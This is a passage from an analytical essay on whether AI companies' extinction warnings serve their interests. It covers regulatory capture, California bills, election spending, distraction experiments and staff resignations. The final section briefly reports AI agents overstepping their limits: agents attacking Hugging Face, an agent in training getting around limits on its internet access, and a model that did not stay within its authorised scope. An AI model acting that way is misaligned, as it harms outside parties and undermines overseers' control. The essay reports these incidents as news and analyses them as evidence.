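The journalist Garrison Lovely argued against the critique in late 2024, saying that if talk of extinction benefits the technology industry, the heads of its largest companies should be spreading it, but most of them play down the danger. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the idea of a hostile AI overlord was overhyped. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about AGI arriving, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Among the leaders of the largest technology companies, Lovely found only Musk saying outright that AI could threaten human existence.

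Lovely also noticed that Altman and Amodei began to sound more cheerful as their companies grew. In 2023, eight years after warning about superhuman AI, Altman said he didn't think people would go extinct. If talk of danger brought in money, one would expect the two men to do more of it as their companies needed to raise larger sums.

This is good evidence against an industry-wide scheme, but weaker evidence against a narrower claim about OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta and Amazon already had famous products and huge profits. A start-up with neither may gain more from a frightening story, and may drop it once it has customers to reassure. Lovely concedes that OpenAI has probably benefited most from the hype. Since he wrote, Amodei and Altman have both started warning more about danger again, so the trend he described has at least partly reversed. Money alone does not easily explain either trend,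 because both companies needed to raise more in 2026 than ever before.

Alex Kantrowitz, who writes Big Technology, objected that warnings fail as marketing because they invite pauses. Chip shares fell a few days later, which supports part of his reasoning. He also thought the uproar could damage OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares. OpenAI did stay out of the market, for a mixture of reasons, but Anthropic sold more shares than planned and at a higher price.

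Kantrowitz's argument also assumes that the company giving the warning bears the cost. If governments or the companies themselves slow the whole industry, every competitor loses revenue, while the company that asked for the slowdown gets credit for being responsible. In June, days after it confidentially filed to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower development, but it was careful to make this conditional on its global peers agreeing. Mowshowitz likewise reads the October filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in but won't slow down alone.

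## Does the story win companies favourable rules, or draw attention from present harms?

A company can gain from strict rules if they cost its competitors more. Critics therefore suspect that talk of dangerous AI helps companies get the laws they want. They also suspect that it distracts lawmakers and the public from the harm AI already does. The record since 2022 gives some support to the first suspicion, but the largest campaign fund for lenient rules has promised innovation rather than warned of disaster. Experiments have found little sign that talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms, though they did not include legislators or research funders.

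### How a warning could shape a law

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only for policies that go against the public interest and result from industry influence. By that definition, lobbying that leads to a good law isn't capture, and neither is a bad law that legislators wrote without industry influence.

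Costly rules can help large companies because much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size. Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $20 million a year on audits and safety staff. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but half for a start-up with revenue of $40 million. The start-up may have to close or sell itself to the larger company, which then has fewer competitors and can charge more. That might well be worth $20 million to the larger company.

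A licensing requirement can shut competitors out. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested that the US government license companies to train powerful models. Emad Mostaque, who ran the smaller company Stability AI, said that licences "are a kinda moat", as reported in The Conversation. According to the same article, OpenAI had reason to want some legal protection because it had built ChatGPT almost entirely from published research, which competitors could copy.

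Warnings could also make companies the main advisers on the rules. Officials who know little about a new technology ask those who know more, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that in AI these tend to be dominant companies with their own interests. Fear that AI will escape control will make legislators want to hear more from the engineers who might control it.

Sincere campaigners can strengthen this effect. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, calls them "Baptists", after the churchgoers whose campaign against Sunday alcohol sales helped bootleggers. By its account, such groups persuade officials to focus mainly on the harm a new technology could do, and industry lobbyists then shape the resulting rules to serve their own interests. A safety campaigner could therefore help OpenAI without taking its money or wanting it to succeed.

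### Critics who fear opposite results

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI laboratory Google Brain and now invests in AI start-ups, told *The Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. Yann LeCun made a similar accusation that month against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. LeCun led AI research at Meta at the time, and restrictions on open models would have hurt the company because it gave its models away.

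David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's adviser on AI, claimed on 14 October 2025 that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said the company was mainly responsible for a rush of state laws that was damaging start-ups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI, also defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

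Critics of corporate power expect the story to win companies favourable rules. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI executives with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI executives, he argues, point to a much larger future harm, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and the companies seem the only ones able to control what they have built. He thinks this helped them weaken the European Union's AI Act and offer voluntary rules instead. He doubts that they planned this together, and thinks they more likely saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

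Kayser-Bril mentions that even the nuclear industry never tried to frighten the public and always played down the chance of catastrophe. He means this to show how unusual AI companies are, but it is also a reason to doubt that the strategy works. If frightening the public reliably produced lenient rules, nuclear companies, which have hired lobbyists for decades, would probably have tried it.

Ng, LeCun and Sacks fear too much regulation, and Kayser-Bril fears too little. One law can't easily regulate both too much and too little, although a company might win strict licensing for newcomers and lax supervision for itself. People who watch the lobbying can help show which fear fits better.

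In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts from government, universities, foundations and think tanks. They approached nobody who worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those thought it wasn't happening. One said that barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars anyway, and the other said that AI companies were not yet selling their products well enough to need protection. Anthropic's revenue shows that the second reason is now out of date.

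The experts were most concerned about agenda-setting, the power to decide which problems officials discuss, and named it in 15 of the 17 interviews. In their examples, corporate lobbyists told officials that regulation would hand victory to China, or that safety would come at the expense of innovation. One interviewee described executives who dismissed outside experts' fears by saying that people who really build AI aren't afraid of it. These examples don't fit the idea that companies rely mainly on fear. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American policy yet.

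Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles from around four events, the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 instances. Claims that regulation stifles innovation or is needless red tape were among the most common. News articles show what journalists noticed, not everything that lobbyists did, and the researchers openly oppose the industry's influence. But their result is more informative because of that opposition, since they would have had every reason to report it if warnings of extinction had been the most common.

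On the other side of politics, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator for AI, but concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out in recent decades. So the market-minded critique, that companies will use regulation to block competitors, describes something that could happen, while the account from critics of corporate power is closer to what companies usually want. Neither group treats fear of extinction as the main factor.

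### What OpenAI wanted from Europe

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI argued in comments on the EU's draft AI Act that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as "high risk", a category with strict legal duties. *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) used documents to reveal the lobbying the following June, when the company was publicly asking for stronger safeguards. The argument succeeded, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*. OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views and that the draft had changed a good deal since.

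Here OpenAI asked for fewer rules on itself by playing the danger down. It told different audiences different things, which is a fair reason to distrust it, but the episode doesn't show that talk of extinction produces lenient laws. In 2023 Altman also warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if the rules became too burdensome, a threat any manufacturer could make.

Small companies lobbied for exemptions too. Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who helped found Mistral, a start-up that hadn't built its business on warnings about the end of humanity. He then pressed for a provision that would have freed the company from some of the AI Act's requirements.

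### Two California bills

California offers a better test, because the state considered two bills aimed specifically at catastrophic risk, both written by state senator Scott Wiener. The first, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so few start-ups would have had to follow it directly.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Safety plans, outside audits, the ability to shut a model down | Published safety plans, reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers |
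| Anthropic | Asked for weaker enforcement, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed the bill |
| OpenAI | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead |
| Outcome | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it | Newsom signed it |

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, though large companies should have welcomed it if they wanted strict rules to keep competitors out. Elon Musk, whose company xAI the bill would have covered, supported it. Anthropic came close to supporting it, but only after legislators had accepted several of its requests, including dropping plans for a new state agency and limiting penalties imposed before any harm occurs.

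SB 53 is milder. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so Sacks's general complaint that state laws damage start-ups is hard to apply to it. The complaint makes more sense for laws that also cover small companies, or for the cost of following fifty different sets of rules.

The law binds Anthropic only loosely. The highest fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A company must follow the safety plan it publishes, but it writes the plan itself and may change it. Anthropic changed its own policy in February 2026, dropping a pledge to pause. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic said the bill would formalise things the company already did. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues had predicted this kind of support more than a year earlier, reasoning that a large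 company might want its existing practices written into law so that its competitors would have to catch up while it spent nothing extra.

That is a fairly modest commercial advantage, and the public may also gain if careless competitors have to behave more like careful ones. It would count as capture only if the law were worse for the public than whatever would have passed without Anthropic's support. SB 1047 had failed the year before, so the likely alternative to SB 53 was no law.

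### Rival funds in the 2026 elections

In 2025 and 2026, people connected with AI companies funded two opposing political networks. Leading the Future wants a single set of light national rules in place of differing state laws. Public First supports candidates who want stricter oversight. The sums below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

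| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million by September 2026, through Public First Action |
| Best-known donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |
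| Spending on Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores lost his primary in June. The success rates aren't comparable, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, some with hardly any record on AI. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), citing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races, as both mostly withdrew.

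The split between the funds counts against the idea that a united industry uses a single frightening story to get its way. Leading the Future describes its candidates as "pro-innovation", in a statement quoted by Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Warnings of extinction are of little use to it, because they are an argument for the laws it opposes. Brockman also gave his own money, not OpenAI's. He dropped a second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores.

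Anthropic is the hardest case for the critique, because it warns of catastrophe and spends heavily to elect people who take the warning seriously. Public First backed Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, and both won. If they pass strict federal rules, Anthropic will have to follow them. But it may expect to comply more cheaply than its competitors, and it sells itself as the careful company, so self-interest and a sincere wish for regulation could lead to the same donations. Its motives would be easier to judge if Congress considered a rule that would cost Anthropic more than OpenAI, such as a limit on AI systems that carry out research.

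Money didn't always buy agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state regulation that the fund's donors oppose. But the fund has an easier job than its rival. A federal law must pass both houses of Congress and avoid a veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so people who want no new rules can win by stopping a bill at any stage. This advantage is another reason to worry more about weak rules than excessive ones.

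### Three proposals in September 2026

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, according to Reuters. This was a real change from March 2025, when it asked the Trump administration for relief from state laws and offered voluntary cooperation in return. How much mandatory rules would restrict OpenAI depends on whether they replace stricter state laws. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, that is the main issue between the two political funds. A weak national law that cancelled all state laws could leave OpenAI with fewer obligations than before.

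Three days later Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, though no law holds either company to its commitment.

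Coordination among companies deserves the closest scrutiny. When competitors agree to limit what they produce, prices usually rise, and American competition law treats such agreements severely. A pact on the pace of AI development could protect today's leaders from expensive competition with one another, but they could also lose their lead if a company outside the pact kept going. Amodei's proposal would bind Anthropic, but the part on coordination would do so only if its competitors also agreed to be bound.

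On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI had asked for mandatory rules twenty days earlier.

Kayser-Bril would predict this outcome, in which alarming talk ends with companies promising to supervise themselves. But a public warning isn't the only likely cause. Trump had rejected further restrictions on AI earlier in the month, and two of the signatories, Meta and Nvidia, have mostly played down the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic may have accepted the accord because it was all the White House would offer. If they keep asking Congress for binding rules now that they have a voluntary accord to point to, it will be harder to say that the accord was what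 they wanted.

### The argument that extinction talk is a distraction

The second charge doesn't require any particular law. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender set it out in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded, and Bender is a linguist. They list harms that don't depend on any future machine:

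- Police arrest the wrong people after errors by facial recognition, and surveillance spreads.
- Automated systems discriminate in housing, criminal justice and health care.
- Companies train models on the work of artists and writers without paying them, and hire poorly paid workers to label disturbing material.
- Employers use automated management to underpay staff, or dismiss people and rehire them at lower wages to correct a machine's output.

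Hanna and Bender accuse company laboratories of publishing weak research that misdirects regulators towards imaginary dangers. In a related argument, Gebru says that the people who warn of extinction are often those who put money into AI companies.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in Undark in 2023 that companies might prefer to discuss extinction because correcting biased systems, protecting privacy and reducing data centres' energy use are expenses that shareholders dislike. He expected efforts to reduce the risk of extinction to consist of vague papers, workshops and some donations to friendly laboratories. He granted that people can in theory care about both kinds of danger, but noted that money and attention are limited. He also believed that most of those who signed the best-known warning were sincere.

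His prediction about cost now looks wrong. By 2026 people who feared catastrophe were asking for outside evaluators, limits on research and slower development, all of which could cost the companies far more than a workshop. The argument that attention is limited is stronger, because a Senate committee that spends a day on superintelligence has less time for facial recognition.

However, moving attention from one danger to another is only a mistake if the second danger deserves less of it. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that called for less talk of AI doomsday, argues in its title that the bigger the possible disaster, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% will think that facial recognition distracts from it. Hanna and Bender call the danger imagined, so for them any attention to it is wasted.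 Calling either danger a distraction assumes a view of how likely claim (c), loss of control or extinction, is, so it can't be used to argue for that view.

Whether talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms is a separate question, and one that researchers can test.

### Five headlines and 10,800 people

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned each person to one of four groups: one read about AI's catastrophic risks, one about its present harms, one about its benefits, and one read nothing. Each group that read about AI saw five headlines with short introductions. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York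 Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be. As expected, the catastrophic headlines raised belief in AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

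| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after catastrophic headlines | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
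| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted *p*-value is roughly the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many comparisons. By the usual standard, a value below 0.05 counts as evidence of an effect. If catastrophic headlines distracted people from present harms, the changes should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, although only one of those is clearly more than chance.

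The exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, just short of statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with a larger sample and found a small change in the other direction. The drop was therefore probably chance, though readers who know only the paper's title wouldn't guess that it had occurred. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

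The ratings also don't measure how people would choose between causes. A participant can rate both dangers at nine out of ten, but someone with one evening a week for politics has to choose which to spend it on. The survey used only five headlines, far less exposure than people had in the autumn of 2026, when extinction was in the news every day.

The midterm elections offer a rough check on both points. They followed two months of argument about whether AI would kill everyone, yet voters still acted on more immediate concerns. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, and several Democrats won after campaigning on local unease about them, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler describe in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. These results can't show how people would have voted without the warnings, but they make it unlikely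 that the public had lost interest in everyday harms.

Talk of extinction may be a poor way for a company to distract the public from problems such as unemployment. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not moved the public to lasting action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. Concern rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Some of these researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to get the public involved in AI policy, so they would gain nothing by dismissing a message that worked.

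### Do legislators and funders get distracted?

Surveys of the public leave out the people who set agendas and budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's work, treating their result as evidence against the idea that individuals get distracted from present harms but leaving open what happens to official agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. A minister could drop a bill on biased hiring software because superintelligence seems more urgent, even if no voter's opinion had changed.

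Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to settle the matter by writing the distraction argument out formally:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It (a) increases hype and investment, (b) lets technology executives dominate debate about policy while they call for self-regulation, (c) lets companies frame that debate around the future, and (d) leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
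2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of AI today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so anyone who defends the warnings has to reject one of them. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect occurs, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms.

They accept that investment rose, with funding for generative AI reaching $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the figure for 2022. But they think ChatGPT caused both the rise in investment and the growing fear of extinction. This is plausible for 2023, although the fear may also have added to the investment.

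They reply that the heads of large companies have dominated policy in many industries, usually by playing down risks, as in tobacco and energy. AI executives would probably have had the same access without any talk of extinction. This is a good reply to the claim that the warnings gave executives their power, but a weaker one to the claim that the warnings help them use it.

The paper finds little evidence that companies steer debate towards the future. One of its examples is that Google's chief executive in 2024 called historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model unacceptable and withdrew the feature. But the pictures had already caused a scandal, and a company's response to a scandal is weak evidence of what its lobbyists choose to discuss in private. The other example is better. Whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from telling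 regulators about safety risks, which would be odd behaviour for a company trying to draw attention to danger.

For the fourth effect, they cite California, where Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Events since then mostly support them. Newsom did sign a law on catastrophic risk in 2025, but two weeks later he signed another on companion chatbots, a present danger to children. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, including its protections against present harms, but he did so to remove obstacles to AI development, not out of fear of superintelligence.

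Against the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues argue that attention isn't a fixed quantity, since concern about one danger of AI can lead people to notice others. They admit there are some trade-offs. Removing prejudice from a model's training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent a loss of control, so a regulator with a small budget would have to choose between the two.

Their analysis is useful mainly because it separates claims that critics tend to combine. But it makes the critics' case harder to defend than necessary, because its first premise requires all four effects, while a critic needs to show only one way the warnings do damage. Much of the evidence that attention isn't fixed comes from a single analysis of search trends, grants and policies in 2023, which is early for budgets to have changed. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised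 that year's open letter calling for a pause. Critics accuse the institute, among other groups, of causing the distraction, so it matters that the examples are public and others can check them.

The best evidence on the other side concerns international leaders. Kayser-Bril says that American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks, though the White House's 2016 report discussed fears of superintelligence and concluded that they should have little influence on current policy. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction that company heads had signed in May, and praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. At the summit that Britain held two months later, three of the four discussions of risk were about catastrophic misuse, unpredictable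 advances or loss of control.

Talk of extinction did change what leaders discussed, but it is less clear that it drew attention from present harms. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, kept its rules on discriminatory and intrusive uses of AI and added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. Birhane and colleagues report that von der Leyen openly called for deregulation in October 2025, and they place this in a pattern of pressure for simpler rules and less red tape. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, including one on election deepfakes, so senators had not dropped present harms either.

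To test whether warnings about future AI draw attention from present harms, researchers could count the bills, committee hours, regulators' staff and research grants devoted to each kind of danger before and after the warnings of spring 2023. They could also compare countries where leaders took up the warnings with countries where they didn't. They would have to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, which made every danger of AI seem more urgent at about the same time.

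## Who gains from which answer, and who has paid a price for theirs?

Almost everyone who argues in public about whether machines will surpass people has something to gain if people accept their answer, including the critics who accuse AI companies of self-interest. Some people have also given up jobs or shares because they fear AI, and in 2026 companies held back training and a new model. These sacrifices are good evidence that the fear is sincere, but much weaker evidence that it is justified.

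### Interests on every side

The same company can gain from one claim about AI and lose from another. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train leading AI models, sells more of them if people believe that machines will soon surpass people. It sells fewer if fear of losing control of AI, or of extinction, makes its customers slow down. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he admired Coxon's courage but condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

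One would expect that from a man who sells chips. But in September Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* linked to a report that Nvidia was discussing a $10 billion investment in Anthropic's share sale. Nvidia did buy shares in November, so Huang put money into a company whose chief executive warns of catastrophe.

Academics usually have less money at stake, though they compete for students and grants. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" that brings universities plenty of students. She also compares academics' long-standing suspicion of the field to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

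The table gives one interest and one statement or act for each group.

| Who | Documented interest | Answers that would help them | What they said or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-company executives | Their companies' valuations depend on machines taking over much more cognitive work | Yes to (a) and (b); (c) could help or hurt | Dario Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25% |
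| Employees with shares | Anthropic's staff start to own their shares after six months | Yes to (a) and (b); (c) could help or hurt | Evan Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan for making superintelligence safe |
| Investors | Jaan Tallinn led the first large investment in Anthropic | Yes to (a) and (b) | Tallinn signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause |
| Nvidia | It sells the chips and owns Anthropic shares | Yes to (a) and (b), no to (c) | Huang calls predictions of armageddon irresponsible |
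| Meta | Strict rules could stop it from giving models away | Yes to (a) and (b), no to (c) | Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry needn't slow down |
| Academic researchers | They get more students and grants when AI seems important | Yes to (a) | Saphra compares suspicion of AI safety to suspicion of religious recruiters |
| Safety non-profits and their donors | Palisade Research needs support for its work on AI risk | Yes to (b) and (c) | Palisade admits that its interviews with company staff are unrepresentative |
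| Critics, journalists and authors | The news site Zeteo sells essays on the dispute | Whichever answer readers will pay for | Paris Marx writes in Zeteo that people should treat the industry's warnings with caution |

Several of these people spoke or acted against their apparent interest. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reports Hubinger's remark, which a company would not want a senior employee to make weeks before it offers shares. He added that Anthropic was "trying its best". Meta's position is also more complicated than the table shows. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg mentioned in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

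Zeteo had the safest position, because it could earn money whichever side was right. It published Marx's essay alongside an opposing one by Nate Soares and sold both to subscribers.

People on both sides try to win the argument by exposing motives. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, catalogue what they consider the sceptics' mistakes and reject the idea that safety research is a scheme to collect money. They argue that humanity would be better off for having checked, even if safety turned out to be easy and every researcher lost their job. That may be so, but people who do useful work can still exaggerate the need for it. In their introduction they also promise to "implicitly reveal the motivations" of the critics, but they later say they can't comment on hidden motives in good faith. The later position is wiser, because ignoring every interested party would leave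 almost nobody to listen to.

### The researchers who left

Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 partly so he could talk more freely about AI's dangers, according to Prospect. He also cited his age, 75, and he had sold his company to Google a decade earlier, so he probably gave up little that he needed by leaving. It may have been harder for him to say that he partly regretted his life's work.

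Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, had more to lose when he left OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox reported the practice that May, OpenAI abandoned it, and he kept the shares. He refused before he knew he would keep them, so his refusal is nearly as good evidence of his sincerity as losing them would have been.

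Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before he was due to receive his first shares, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*. The company went public about ten weeks later. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which is true, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. If warnings of extinction make AI companies more valuable, as some critics believe, he could profit from his own warnings. But he was also asking for coordinated limits on AI development, which would more likely reduce the value of his OpenAI shares.

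Coxon's testimony covers less than the headlines implied. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." According to Hindustan Times, he also rejects the label of whistleblower, since he revealed no company secrets. His claim that the companies gamble with people's lives is therefore mostly a judgement about where the race leads, and his testimony is better evidence of what his colleagues believe.

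David Robinson is in some ways a more useful witness. He resigned from OpenAI around the start of October 2026, after leading the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). A colleague, Joshua Achiam, wrote that Robinson had not arrived with fixed opinions about existential risk and, as far as Achiam knew, was not an effective altruist. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes both men at length.

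Robinson thinks AI companies should operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he never knowingly met a colleague who had worked on keeping aircraft or reactors safe. His account is first-hand evidence of how the company works. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. But Mowshowitz notes that Robinson isn't very worried about extinction, so his departure supports the claim that OpenAI is careless much more than it supports (c).

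Other people resigned for different reasons, so not every departure counts as support for (c). Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would lead the company to manipulate its users. In the same week Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned with a letter saying that "the world is in peril". Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over "killer drones", according to Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’*.

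Most worried employees stay in their jobs. Down To Earth reports that hundreds of them signed a letter in July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for a slowdown. Signing it took some courage, but much less sacrifice than resigning. The signatories also asked for something their employers could accept without falling behind one another, and two months later Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title.

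Employees who say nothing publicly may still be worried, so their silence is poor evidence that they feel safe. In 2024, researchers working on a report for the US State Department heard concerns privately from employees of several frontier companies. Many of them expected to lose their influence over important decisions if they spoke publicly, according to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*.

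### What the companies gave up

OpenAI's most expensive decisions came after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August 2026 it said it had paused some training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until the end of the month. In September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a much broader pause affecting its most capable models. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

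Delays can let competitors get ahead, so these decisions count against the idea that safety at OpenAI is only talk. But they don't show that the company fears extinction, because it also had business reasons to make them. Few customers would want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another break-in could bring lawsuits. OpenAI may still be sincere about safety, just as a car maker may be sincere about fixing bad brakes when the recall also protects its business.

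In February, Anthropic removed the best-known promise in its safety policy, which was to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. But in August it stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

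A company gives up nothing by pledging to pause until it has to do so, and as far as is publicly known, Anthropic's pledge never made it stop developing a model. The obvious explanation for dropping the pledge is that the company valued safety until it became expensive. Anthropic's defenders can answer that a company that sincerely fears AI might still refuse to stop alone, because a less careful competitor would then take the lead. Down To Earth considers this perhaps the main reason worried companies keep building. Both explanations predict that Anthropic would drop the pledge, so the decision isn't evidence for one over the other.

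How a company treats rules that would stop every company is a better test. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, complains in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic quietly circulated a draft federal law that would make it very hard for the government to halt a dangerous model. Any order to stop would expire after 45 days, after which the government would have to prove its whole case again. A company that objected only to stopping alone would have little reason to want this. Anthropic could reasonably fear that officials would abuse the power to halt models, especially after its dispute with the Pentagon. Still, if Wiblin describes the draft correctly, it is stronger evidence against the company than the dropped pledge.

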